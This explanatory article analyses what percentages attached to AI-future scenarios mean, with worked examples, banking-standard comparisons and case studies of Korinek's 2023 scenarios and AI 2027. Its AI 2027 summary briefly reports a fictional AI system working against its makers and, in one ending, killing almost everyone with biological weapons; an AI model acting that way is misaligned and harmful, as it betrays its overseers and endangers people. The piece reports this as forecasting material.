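# Interpreting the probability weights given to AI scenarios

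## Scenarios, probabilities and the weights that join them

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often describe several possible courses, such as slow, moderate and rapid progress, and give each a percentage. Each description is a scenario, and the percentage is its weight. Governments, companies and researchers can use these weights to decide which futures to prepare for and how much to spend on each. A weight is harder to interpret than the chance of rain in a weather report. Rain is a simple event that anyone can check, but a scenario may run to many pages of detail, and it is often unclear exactly what the percentage is the probability of.

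### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes one way the future could go, in anything from a single sentence to a month-by-month story. Climate researchers have long used scenarios, and the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, cites a definition that also works for AI: "a plausible description of how the future might develop", based on a consistent set of assumptions. A scenario can meet this definition without being likely, because it only has to be plausible and not contradict itself.

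Many scenarios begin as a list of uncertain features of the world. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, treats a scenario as a combination of such features, each set to a particular value, often with a narrative added. One of its examples combines three assumptions about when human-level AI arrives (in about five years, in about twenty, or business as usual) with three about how hard it is to make AI safe, which gives nine scenarios.

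Planners use scenarios to test plans. *AI Scenarios 2030* (British Government Office for Science, 2026) builds five scenarios from six uncertain features. Two of them, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, both assume that AI in 2030 will match most people at most mental tasks. In Augmented Growth, labour markets adapt and many new roles appear, while in Transformation Economy, AI pushes people out of most tasks and the profits largely go abroad. A ministry can test a retraining scheme against both scenarios and find out whether it would fail in either without knowing which is likelier.

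A forecast gives a probability for an event that someone can later check, such as a 30% chance that an AI system will pass a named programming test by the end of 2028. The National Academy of Public Administration's *The Value of Strategic Foresight* (2016) says that the value of forecasting depends directly on its accuracy about discrete events, and that the value of scenario work is less obvious. The IPCC's poster on climate scenarios, *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*, states that scenarios are "neither predictions, projections nor forecasts".

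Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that forecasting websites have to write concrete criteria for "AI reaches human level" because nobody could check it as it stands. These criteria are narrower and so easier to meet, which means the dates on such sites are probably earlier than the dates experts give for broader definitions.

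Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) trace the split between scenario planning and forecasting to a disagreement about what people can know. Scenario planners hold that there are too many possible futures to judge anything but their plausibility, while forecasters believe that they can calculate the odds. Planners sometimes have good reason to set the odds aside. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials need to plan fully for a conflict over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 9/11, even if they think it improbable, because so much would depend on the response.

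An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, Convergence Analysis notes, but most strategies will work in some and fail in others. A planner choosing between them therefore has to judge which scenarios are likelier, and the most direct way to express that judgment is to give each scenario a probability weight. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman propose a less direct way in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus. They break a scenario down into the forces that drive it and the signs that would indicate it, turn the signs into checkable questions, and use forecasters' probabilities for those questions to inform the scenario. Each of those probabilities applies to a small event with a stated test, whereas a weight applies to the entire scenario and doesn't by itself show which outcomes the scenario includes.

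Expert surveys and forecasting websites publish percentages, such as the answers to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical forum post, quotes that question in full. Government foresight reports and economic modelling papers often publish no percentages. The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods out of its scope, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) attaches no probabilities to its modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. A long narrative such as AI 2027, a detailed story of very fast progress, has a weight only if its authors or readers add one.

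### The terms, with one example

The question of when AI will first be able to do a programmer's whole job must be made more precise before anyone can assign probabilities to it. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often treat as one: a capability exists in some laboratory, businesses put it to use, and society changes measurably as a result. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. In the programmer question, "able to" means only that such a system exists somewhere. Suppose a forecaster gives the following probabilities, which are made up for this example.

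| First year in which AI can do a programmer's whole job | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 or earlier | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 20% | 25% |
| 2029 | 15% | 40% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031 | 10% | 60% |
| 2032 to 2040, spread evenly | 25% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

The **outcome space** is the set of all the ways things could turn out. Here it contains every possible year and "never". Its level of detail depends on the question. If the forecaster also cared which country got there first, each outcome would pair a year with a country. Each further feature multiplies the number of outcomes. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues whose 14 features have 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios.

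A **partition** divides the outcome space into parts that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The seven rows of the table form one. So does a coarser division into "by the end of 2028", "2029 to 2031" and "2032 or later, or never", which have probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40% on the forecaster's numbers. "By the end of 2028" and "by the end of 2031" do not form a partition, because both include 2028 and neither includes 2035. The five British scenarios do not form one either. The Government Office for Science states that the real future will include elements from each and could pass from one into another.

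The percentages are **degrees of belief**, measures of how strongly a person expects something given what she knows. The forecaster's 20% for AI mastering programming by 2028 means that she is as confident of it as she would be of drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls among 100. She can't get this figure by counting outcomes, because the next twenty years will happen only once. Forecasters usually start from the frequency of similar past events, but for many questions about advanced AI, as Convergence Analysis points out, there is no clear set of similar events.

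Two people can have different degrees of belief without either having miscalculated. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. The Government Office for Science holds that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. That is a fair warning against reading 20% as a measurement, but a weaker objection to degrees of belief as such, because they are meant to record a person's uncertainty, not remove it.

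Degrees of belief are personal, but the probabilities a person gives to the parts of a partition must add up to 100%, because exactly one part will come true. Suppose a man gives 40% to each of the three periods above, 120% in all, and is willing to bet on those figures. He will pay 40 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if AI masters the job by the end of 2028, and the same for a ticket on each of the other two periods. The three tickets cost him $1.20 and only one will return a dollar, so he loses 20 cents whatever happens. If his percentages added up to only 80%, he would sell all three tickets for a total of 80 cents and owe a dollar on one of them, again losing 20 cents.

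Scenario weights have to add up to 100% only when the scenarios form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will happen. Weights on overlapping scenarios can correctly add up to more than 100%, and weights on a set with gaps can add up to less. When published weights add up to exactly 100%, whoever assigned them has treated the scenarios as a partition, but the descriptions may still overlap or leave out some futures.

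**Conditional probability** is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. To find it, divide the probability that both are true by the probability of the assumption:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The forecaster thinks it 50% likely that AI can do the job by the end of 2030, with 25% on the years up to the end of 2028 and 25% on 2029 and 2030 together. She therefore thinks it 75% likely that AI still cannot do the job at the end of 2028. On that assumption, the probability that it can by the end of 2030 is 25 divided by 75, or one third. If 2029 began without such a system, and she had learned nothing else in the meantime, her 50% would have fallen to about 33%. Conditional probabilities also matter to anyone who hopes to influence the outcome. Sarma and colleagues argue that a decision-maker can learn little from a bare 20% about whether a given action would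 change the figure, and they recommend questions of the form "how would the timeline shift if investment or diplomacy took this course?"

A full set of probabilities like the one in the table is a distribution, and people often reduce it to one figure. The **mode** is the single most likely outcome, here 2028, although the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the day will come in another year or never. The **median** is the point with half the probability on either side, here the end of 2030. In surveys, "median" can also mean the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and a survey can involve both meanings at once. For example, Sarma and colleagues report a date of 2047 from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. A headline such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" means that the typical answer gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by that year and a 50% chance that it will come later or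 never.

The **expected value** is an average in which each possible result counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose a college that teaches programming predicts 100 new students in 2031 if AI can do the whole job by the end of 2030, and 500 if it cannot. With a probability of 50% for each, the expected number is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 500 = 300. If the college hires teachers for 300 students, it will have too many in the first case and too few in the second. The expected value is useful for comparing plans over many possible outcomes, even though it may not be one of those outcomes. It cannot be calculated for the year in which AI can do the whole job if "never" is a possible result, because "never" cannot be averaged with dates.

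### One percentage, two readers

Suppose a research institute publishes three stories about AI up to 2030 and prints 20% beside the one titled "Rapid progress". In this story, an American company has an AI system in March 2028 that can do a programmer's whole job. By autumn, copies of the system do most of the company's research. In 2029 an AI system designs a drug that cures a common cancer, and in 2030 the United States and China sign a treaty to limit the largest computing centres.

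An actuary who reads the report objects that four things have to happen, in the right order and at about the right time. Even if each had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of all four would be ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%, and she thinks 50% is generous for an event with a specified month and nationality. She concludes that such a detailed story cannot have a 20% chance and that the institute does not understand probability.

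A civil servant reads the same page and sees nothing odd in it, because he takes 20% as the chance of fast progress in general and the story as one example of it. He would still call the result rapid progress if the company were Chinese, the breakthrough were a better battery instead of a cure, and the treaty never came.

The actuary and the civil servant may not disagree about AI. She gave a weight to something close to a single outcome, while he gave one to a wide range of outcomes around it. If they were asked each other's question, she might well put the chance of fast progress in general at 20%, and he might put the chance of that exact story at much less than 1%.

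If the actuary dismisses the figure as absurd, she may also stop preparing for fast progress, although her argument applies only to the story as written. The civil servant cannot tell whether the 20% includes a future in which AI learns to do a programmer's job in 2030 and little else changes, because the institute has not said which futures count as "rapid". It may not have had a bounded set of futures in mind at all. Its staff may instead have asked experts which of the three stories the world would most resemble, a question that assigns every future to one of the three, however little it looks like any of them. The page would show 20% in each case, so a reader has to look up the question the forecasters were answering to know what the number measures.

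## What a scenario's weight can refer to

Published weights can have several meanings besides the three possible ones for the 20% beside the "Rapid progress" story, and some are not probabilities of any event. Holding one belief fixed and working out the weight under each meaning shows how much the meanings differ.

Suppose an analyst is forecasting the best score that any AI system will have in 2030 on some test of ability. Her belief follows a **normal distribution**, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. She therefore puts about 68% probability on a score between 30 and 70, which is within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% on a score between 10 and 90, which is within two. A report describes three scenarios: slow progress with a score of 30, moderate progress with 50 and rapid progress with 80. All these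 numbers are made up, and the analyst's belief stays the same throughout.

To find the chance of a score above some value x, she works out how many standard deviations x lies above the mean and looks the result up in a table of the normal curve:

P(score above x) = 1 − Φ((x − 50) / 20)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. For a score of 80, z = 30 / 20 = 1.5, and 1 − Φ(1.5) is about 7%.

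### Exact-path, region and threshold probability

**Exact-path probability** is the chance that everything in a scenario happens as described. For the rapid scenario, it is zero if "80" means exactly 80, because any single value has zero probability under a smooth curve. If the test reports only whole numbers, a result of 80 covers everything from 79.5 to 80.5 and has a chance of about 0.6%. Each further detail lowers the probability, which was the actuary's objection to the "Rapid progress" story.

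**Region probability** is the chance that the outcome falls within stated boundaries. The three scenarios have no region probabilities until someone sets them. If the report defines slow progress as a score under 35, moderate as 35 to 70 and rapid as 70 or more, the analyst's weights are 23%, 61% and 16%. If it defines rapid progress as 60 or more, she gives the rapid scenario 31%. Both definitions of rapid progress include a score of 80, so a reader who sees only the story can't tell which definition the weight refers to.

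**Threshold probability** is the chance of an outcome at least as extreme as the scenario. For "at least 80" it is about 7%. A threshold also defines a region, but the scenario is at its boundary, so a score of 79 doesn't count, even if a world with that score would look much like the rapid scenario. Thresholds also overlap, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100%. "At least 30", "at least 50" and "at least 80" have probabilities of 84%, 50% and 7%, which total 141% because a score of 85 satisfies all three.

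Bankers often describe scenarios by thresholds. Mondaq's *IFRS 9 What to Expect of an Expectation*, an article on estimating loan losses, treats a "1-in-7" scenario as a point with about 14% of the probability beyond it. It fills in the curve between the known points and calculates the average from that curve, rather than weighting the scenario by 14%.

### Best-match probability and scenario reduction

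**Best-match probability** is the chance that reality turns out closer to this scenario than to any other in the set. The cut points are halfway between neighbouring scenarios, at 40 and 65. The analyst's weights are therefore 31% for slow progress (scores below 40), 46% for moderate progress (40 to 65) and 23% for rapid progress (above 65). The 23% is more than three times her probability of a score of 80 or more, because it includes scores such as 66 that are well short of what the rapid-progress scenario describes.

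A best-match weight also depends on where the other scenarios are. Suppose a new edition of the report moves the rapid scenario from 80 to 90 because the old version seemed too mild. The upper cut point moves from 65 to 70, so the rapid scenario's weight falls from 23% to 16% and the moderate scenario's rises from 46% to 53%. The analyst hasn't changed her mind about AI, but a newspaper comparing the two editions could easily report that she now thinks rapid progress is less likely.

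People sometimes explain a weight as "the share of the outcome space that the scenario stands for". Mathematicians who plan electricity production have made this idea exact. They may start with hundreds of scenarios for next week's demand, each with a probability, and need to cut them to a number that a computer can handle. *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming* (Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch, 2003) shows which weights the remaining scenarios should have. It measures the difference between the reduced set and the original by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other, and the best weights make this difference as small as possible.

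The answer is simple. A deleted scenario's probability has to go somewhere, and the cheapest place is the nearest survivor. The new weight of a surviving scenario j is therefore

new weight of j = old probability of j + the probabilities of all deleted scenarios nearest to j

For example, five scores of 20, 30, 50, 60 and 80 have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. If 20 and 60 are deleted, the 10% on 20 goes to 30, which then has 30%, and the 20% on 60 goes to 50, which then has 60%. The score of 80 keeps its 10%. If the analyst reduces her whole curve to the three scenarios in this way, she gets 31%, 46% and 23% again, so her best-match probabilities are the weights that the reduction rule prescribes.

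In their test, Dupačová and colleagues began with 729 equally likely patterns of electricity demand, so each had a probability of about 0.14%. They measured accuracy on a scale from zero for the best single pattern to 100% for the full set. Deleting half the patterns lowered accuracy only to about 90%, and keeping just ten still gave about 50%. Those ten had an average weight of 10%, about seventy times each pattern's starting weight, although nobody had learned anything new about demand. If only one scenario survives, the rule gives it 100% because no others remain, not because it is certain to happen.

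The rule needs a measure of distance. Dupačová and colleagues choose one that suits the decision. For example, two demand patterns may count as close only if the same production plan would cost about the same under both. AI scenarios seldom come with such a measure. Suppose the rapid scenario includes a treaty between the United States and China and the moderate one doesn't. If the score in 2030 is 60 and the treaty exists, someone who looks at the score will call the moderate scenario closer, while someone who cares mainly about diplomacy will choose the rapid one.

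### Predicted vote share

**Predicted vote share** is the percentage of future judges a respondent expects to pick a scenario as the best match. Suppose 100 judges will look back on 2030, and the analyst expects them all to know the score and choose the scenario nearest to it. One scenario will then get all 100 votes. She gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance of being the one chosen, so she expects it to get 23 votes on average. In this special case, her predicted vote shares equal her best-match probabilities.

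Best-match probabilities and predicted vote shares differ when the judges disagree. Suppose she learned that the score would be 60. The moderate scenario is certain to be the closest on the test score, so its best-match probability is 100%. She may still expect 30 of the 100 judges to choose the rapid scenario because they give weight to the treaty. Her predicted vote shares would then be 70% for moderate and 30% for rapid. The 30% measures disagreement among the judges, since she has no doubt about the score. The dispute over the slow, moderate and rapid percentages of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is about this difference.

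### Weights chosen to make a calculation come out right

Engineers and financial planners often simplify a calculation by replacing a whole probability curve with three weighted points. They choose the weights to give the points nearly the same average and spread as the curve, and such a weight is not the probability of anything.

Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, recommend weights of 18.5%, 63% and 18.5% on the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The outcome has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile. On the analyst's curve, the three percentiles are scores of about 17, 50 and 83. With these weights, the three scores have the same mean (50) and standard deviation (20) as her curve. The 18.5% began as a multiplier in a formula for the average by the statisticians Pearson and Tukey, and Keefer and Bodily proposed treating the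 multipliers as if they were probabilities. It differs from both the 5% chance she gives to a score above 83 and her best-match probability for that point, which would be about 21%.

They had good reason to, because when they tried the approximation on 78 curves of different shapes, its estimate of the mean was never wrong by as much as 0.1%. It also estimated the spread better than a method whose weights are true region probabilities. That method divides the curve into five parts, each with a 20% probability, and represents each part by its median. It estimated the mean reasonably well but the spread poorly, because a single point can't show how much the outcomes within a part vary.

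Oil and gas companies use two other sets of weights, according to *Reexamining Discrete Approximations*. Some put 30%, 40% and 30% on the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and others put 25%, 50% and 25% on the same points. Each company tends to stick to one set. Geologists at two companies could therefore agree completely about an oil field and still give the same optimistic case different weights, 30% at one company and 25% at the other.

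The analyst can do the same for scenarios that are already fixed at 30, 50 and 80. She needs weights that satisfy three conditions:

- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1, so that they add up to 100%
- 30w₁ + 50w₂ + 80w₃ = 50, so that the mean is right
- (30 − 50)²w₁ + (50 − 50)²w₂ + (80 − 50)²w₃ = 20², so that the spread is right

The only solution is 40%, 33% and 27%. The slow scenario now has the largest weight, although the analyst's curve peaks at the moderate one, because 80 is further from the mean than 30 and the slow scenario must have extra weight to balance the 80. Someone who took the 40% as a forecast would wrongly conclude that the analyst expects slow progress.

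### Credence in a model, and planning emphasis

A weight can also express **credence in a model**, the degree of belief that an account of how the world works is correct. Suppose the analyst considers three theories of AI progress. They predict scores of around 30, 50 and 80, each with a standard deviation of 10, and she gives them credences of 30%, 50% and 20%. The combined distribution again has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, although it is no longer exactly normal.

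Her 20% is the probability that the rapid theory is right, which is different from the probability that the score will be closest to 80. The rapid theory could be right and the score still come out at 60 through bad luck, and if the moderate theory is right, there is still a 7% chance of a score above 65. The result also may not settle which theory was right. A score of 65 is 15 points from the predictions of both the moderate and the rapid theory and is equally likely under each, so it gives her no reason to favor either.

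A weight can refer to **planning emphasis**, the share of attention, time or money a planner gives a scenario. The analyst's ministry might spend a quarter of its planning time on each of the slow and moderate scenarios and half on the rapid one, because it has never prepared for anything similar. That split is consistent with a 7% chance of a score of 80 or more. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios that the think tank chose partly as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points" for policy. Spending equal time on each in a workshop wouldn't imply that each had a 20% chance.

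The table shows the weights that follow from the analyst's belief under each reading, except for the planning weights, which the ministry can set as it likes.

| Reading | Slow (30) | Moderate (50) | Rapid (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-path probability, whole-number scores | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Region probability, boundaries at 35 and 70 | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| Threshold probability, "at least this score" | 84% | 50% | 7% |
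| Best-match probability | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| Predicted vote share, if all judges pick the nearest score | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| Weights that reproduce the mean and spread | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Credence in a model | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Planning emphasis | 25% | 25% | 50% |

### What banks' accounting rules require

Many banks have to put weights on scenarios, so their rules are a natural place to look for a definition. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, a bank sets money aside for loans that may go bad. It can estimate its losses in several economic scenarios and calculate their expected value. The IFRS Foundation staff paper *Incorporation of forward-looking scenarios* (2015) gives an example in which unemployment may be 4%, 5% or 6%, with likelihoods of 20%, 50% and 30%. The losses in the three cases are 30, 70 and 170 currency units, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 30 + 0.5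 × 70 + 0.3 × 170 = 92.

The likelihoods add up to 100%, yet unemployment could also be 4.4% or 9%, so the 30% on the worst case must cover more than a rate of exactly 6%. The closest wording in the standard allows a bank to use "a representative sample of the complete distribution", which implies that each scenario stands for others like it. That wording doesn't give the range each scenario covers, and the standard prescribes no particular method, so a bank has to decide whether 5.6% unemployment belongs with the 5% scenario or the 6% one.

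Folpmers (2023), in *When to Change IFRS 9 Scenario Weights for ECL*, complains that standard setters have given banks very little guidance on weighting. He reports that a common choice is 15% for a pessimistic scenario, 70% for a central one and 15% for an optimistic one. He adds that a more extreme scenario should get less weight, so one in which the economy shrinks by 10% deserves less than one in which it shrinks by 1%. When the COVID-19 crisis began, most banks raised the weight of their pessimistic scenario, but some lowered it. A bank that lowered the weight could still have been more worried than before if it had also made the scenario much worse.

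There is some disagreement about whether weights should change from one period to the next. In the IFRS Foundation's slides *IFRS 9 Forward-looking information and multiple scenarios* (2016), a bank raises the unemployment rate in its worst scenario from 6% to 7.5% and keeps the scenario's weight at 15%. The presenters warn that weights should rarely stay unchanged like this. Folpmers recommends keeping the weights fixed through the economy's ordinary ups and downs and updating the scenarios instead.

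Each view makes sense for a different kind of weight. If a bank always places its pessimistic scenario at the same percentile of its current forecast, the scenario worsens with the outlook and the weight can stay the same, as with Keefer and Bodily's 18.5%. If the weight is a best-match probability and the bank makes the scenario more extreme without changing its forecast, the weight has to fall. In the slides' example, an unchanged 15% could be correct only if the outlook had worsened enough to justify it.

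The staff paper also describes a proposed method for turning a head count into weights. If seven economists expect interest rates to rise by 0.25 percentage points and three expect a rise of one point, the two scenarios get weights of 70% and 30%. The paper allows a bank to choose different weights, and it cautions that several economists' central forecasts may not represent the full range of outcomes. For example, if ten people all shared the analyst's belief and each named the most likely scenario, all ten would say "moderate". A head count would give the rapid scenario no weight, although each of them sees a 23% chance that it will be the closest.

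### Four tests for a published weight

A reader can often work out what a weight refers to even if the publisher hasn't said, starting with whether the weights add up to 100%. Best-match probabilities (apart from ties), predicted vote shares, and region probabilities for a partition all do. Exact-path probabilities for a few detailed stories should add up to far less, and threshold probabilities can add up to almost anything. A total of 100% therefore rules out some readings but leaves several open.

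A request for weights can also leave unclear what they should add up to. The forum post *60+ Possible Futures* asks readers how much "probability mass" they put on each entry in a long list, and it accepts new entries only if they don't substantially overlap with existing ones and seem at least 0.01% likely. But some existing entries could both happen. In one, human-level AI develops gradually over decades or centuries, and in another, AI takes over all economic work and people retire. A reader who treats each entry as a region, covering every future that fits it, could fairly give the list more than 100% in total, while a reader who matches each future to its closest entry would stop at 100%. A commenter on the post preferred to think of the future as a blend of the stories, in which case a weight of 20% would be a story's share of the blend rather than its probability.

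Another test is whether **added detail would lower the number**. Suppose the report adds the treaty to the rapid scenario, and the analyst thinks the treaty is 50% likely if the score is 80. The exact-path probability halves. A region or threshold probability stays the same if its definition mentions only the score, but halves if the treaty becomes part of the definition and is equally likely across the region. A best-match probability may rise or fall, depending on how much the treaty counts towards closeness. If a report's second edition adds ten pages of events to a story and leaves the weight at 20%, the weight was probably never an exact-path probability.

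Readers can also ask whether splitting a scenario would split its weight. It would if rapid progress means any score above 65. The ranges 65 to 80 and above 80 get 16% and 7%, which add up to the original 23%. But suppose the survey designers replace the story at 80 with two stories, at 75 and 85, and ask respondents for the best match. The cutoff between moderate and rapid progress falls from 65 to 62.5, and the new stories get 20% and 7%. Rapid progress now totals 27%, four points more than before, because more stories describe it. Survey designers can therefore raise the total for one kind of future without changing anyone's beliefs.

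Weights also differ in who can decide which scenario came true. If the scenario is a region or threshold, anyone who knows the score can decide. For a best match, someone has to say what counts as close, and for a vote share, the judges themselves have to decide. For a theory of AI progress, there may never be a clear verdict. Nobody decides for Keefer and Bodily's 18.5%, because the point at the 95th percentile was only meant to represent part of a curve. If a publisher can't name a person or rule that would settle which scenario came true, the weight will be hard to check later as a forecast.

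### Korinek's three scenarios of 2023

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes three scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the business-as-usual scenario, AI automates some tasks and displaced workers move into jobs that are more productive on average. In the baseline scenario, AI gradually reaches AGI over 20 years, and in the aggressive scenario it does so within five. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, said he was highly uncertain and estimated that each scenario had a "greater than 10 percent probability of materializing". The estimate reflects his view in December 2023, before several years of fast progress.

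He gave no exact figures, so the scenarios' probabilities can't be totalled. His three lower limits add up to 30%, which leaves up to 70% to be divided among the three scenarios and anything else that might happen. He said the scenarios span a wide range of outcomes but didn't claim that they cover every outcome.

Korinek probably meant each scenario to stand for a range of similar futures, because his figures are too high to plausibly be the probabilities of exact paths. Taken literally, the baseline scenario has AGI arriving at the end of 2043. Someone who gave more than 10% to that year would presumably give nearly as much to 2042 and 2044, so those three years would take up almost a third of the total. The business-as-usual scenario also includes a claim about the jobs that displaced workers find, which makes its exact path even less likely.

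The weights may refer to thresholds, especially in his later wording. In slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), he listed "AGI within 20 years" and "AGI within 3-5 years", again giving each more than 10%. AGI that arrives within five years has also arrived within 20, so on this reading the slower scenario would include the faster one. But he described progress as gradual in one and rapid in the other, which suggests he meant them as alternatives.

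The figures also reflect more than credence in a theory. Korinek connected business as usual with the view that there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks human brains can perform, and the two AGI scenarios with the view that there is one. But he also had to assume how fast AI would advance to estimate when it would reach that limit. If human abilities have a limit and AI takes 60 years to reach it, the next two decades may look much like business as usual. He could therefore believe in the limit and still think business as usual fairly likely for the period that matters to a finance ministry.

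The article suggests that a scenario's weight is the probability that it will be the best match for the future. Korinek advises policymakers to watch test results, investment, AI adoption and economic statistics to find out which scenario the future "most resembles". He doesn't say how to measure resemblance, and the closest scenario can depend on the measure. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2035, 12 years after the article. The aggressive scenario is closer in years, since its date is seven years earlier and the baseline date is eight years later. But the baseline is closer in proportion, since 12 years is 2.4 times the aggressive scenario's five, while the baseline's 20 is only about 1.7 times 12. The business-as-usual scenario has no date, and it is unclear which scenario an arrival in 2060 would match.

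Korinek's estimate still serves his purpose. He wanted governments to test their tax systems and social safety nets against all three scenarios, and a chance of more than 10% is a good reason to do so under any sensible reading. But to calculate the average wage to expect in 2040, an economist would have to decide which futures each scenario covers and then supply the percentages herself.

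## Why a detailed best guess is still very unlikely to happen as written

Korinek described each of his scenarios in a few sentences and gave each a rough weight. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is instead a long story, told month by month in places, with no percentage attached. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. He and his co-authors called the story their best guess, but they knew when they published it that it had almost no chance of happening as written.

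In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates most of its programming by early 2027, and China steals one of its AI systems. The systems speed up the research that produces their successors, and by the end of 2027 they far surpass people at every mental task. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest system is working against its makers. A committee of officials and executives must then choose between racing on and slowing down, and the story has an ending for each choice. AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 in the race ending, while people stay in control in the slowdown ending.

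### What the authors claimed

In its introduction, *AI 2027* states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that its story is one of many possible futures. According to the first footnote, the authors disagreed somewhat about when AGI would arrive, and they chose a date for the story that was "something like our mode" and earlier than their medians.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, was blunter in the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He asked whether the team thought things would move this fast and answered "sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the work, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, so Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast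 scenario". That is a threshold probability of about 20% that events move at least this fast, and it doesn't cover details such as the theft, the memo or the committee.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, gave the fullest account of the method in an August 2026 episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research (episode 50). The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. A vaguer story would have been likelier, but they thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when each was improbable. On the largest questions, such as the timing, the government's role and whether the AI systems would share human goals, they tried to write what they thought most likely. Then they filled in details they knew were unlikely. For example, they had to specify the AI systems' goals, and Lifland recalled giving the ones they chose perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

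"Best guess" also means different things in different parts of the story. The year is a mode, meaning the single most likely year. *AI 2027* describes the pace of improvement during 2027 as roughly its authors' median, and they thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The slowdown ending is their best guess at what would happen if people stayed in control, though they considered the race ending more likely.

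The authors' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, meaning AI that is better than top human experts at practically every mental task, have moved several times. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, lists these forecasts.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
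| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 (Lifland), August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The post responded to newspapers that had mixed up these figures. Some compared the old mode of 2027 with a new median, which made Kokotajlo's AGI forecast seem to slip by more than three years. His median had moved by only about two and a half. The most likely year moved less. Lifland said on AXRP that his and Kokotajlo's modes were still around 2028 or 2029. When they recorded the episode, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

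### Multiplying the steps

The actuary judged the "Rapid progress" story by multiplying the chances of its four steps. The same product works for a story of any length:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The whole story then has only about an 11% chance, because the probabilities multiply (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). With twenty steps, the chance falls to about 1%. Even if each step had a 90% chance, the ten-step story would have only about a 35% chance.

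| Number of steps | 80% each | 90% each | 95% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 8% |

*AI 2027* has far more than fifty steps. Its short passage on late 2026 alone has the stock market rising 30% that year, 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington, and the job market for junior programmers in turmoil. Nobody would give each of these a 95% chance, and the exact-path probability of the full story is too small to be worth estimating. The story may still seem likely to readers, because people tend to find a detailed story more likely than a less detailed one.

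The formula uses the probability of each step *given the earlier ones*, a condition that critics of long scenarios sometimes leave out. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance, but the second is 90% likely if the first happens. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, while multiplying the two separate figures gives only 25%. Many steps in *AI 2027* depend on each other like this. Lifland expects that if AI that can do all programming arrives quickly, progress afterwards will also be fast, because both would be evidence that each improvement takes less computing power and research than expected. Multiplying separate estimates of the two would therefore understate the story's probability. This correction matters a good deal for two or three large steps, but a story with hundreds of small ones is still very unlikely after it is made.

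### Whether the arithmetic refutes the scenario

Multiplying the probabilities shows that the exact path is very unlikely to happen. The same is true of every detailed account of the future, including the one that turns out to be correct, so some readers are wrong to ignore the scenario for this reason.

A planner usually cares whether something close to the scenario happens. If each step in the ten-step story has an 80% chance of happening, regardless of the others, the chance that all ten happen is 11%, but the chance that at least seven do is 88%. If the only steps that don't happen are a protest, a stock price and the month of a theft, the outcome may still resemble the story.

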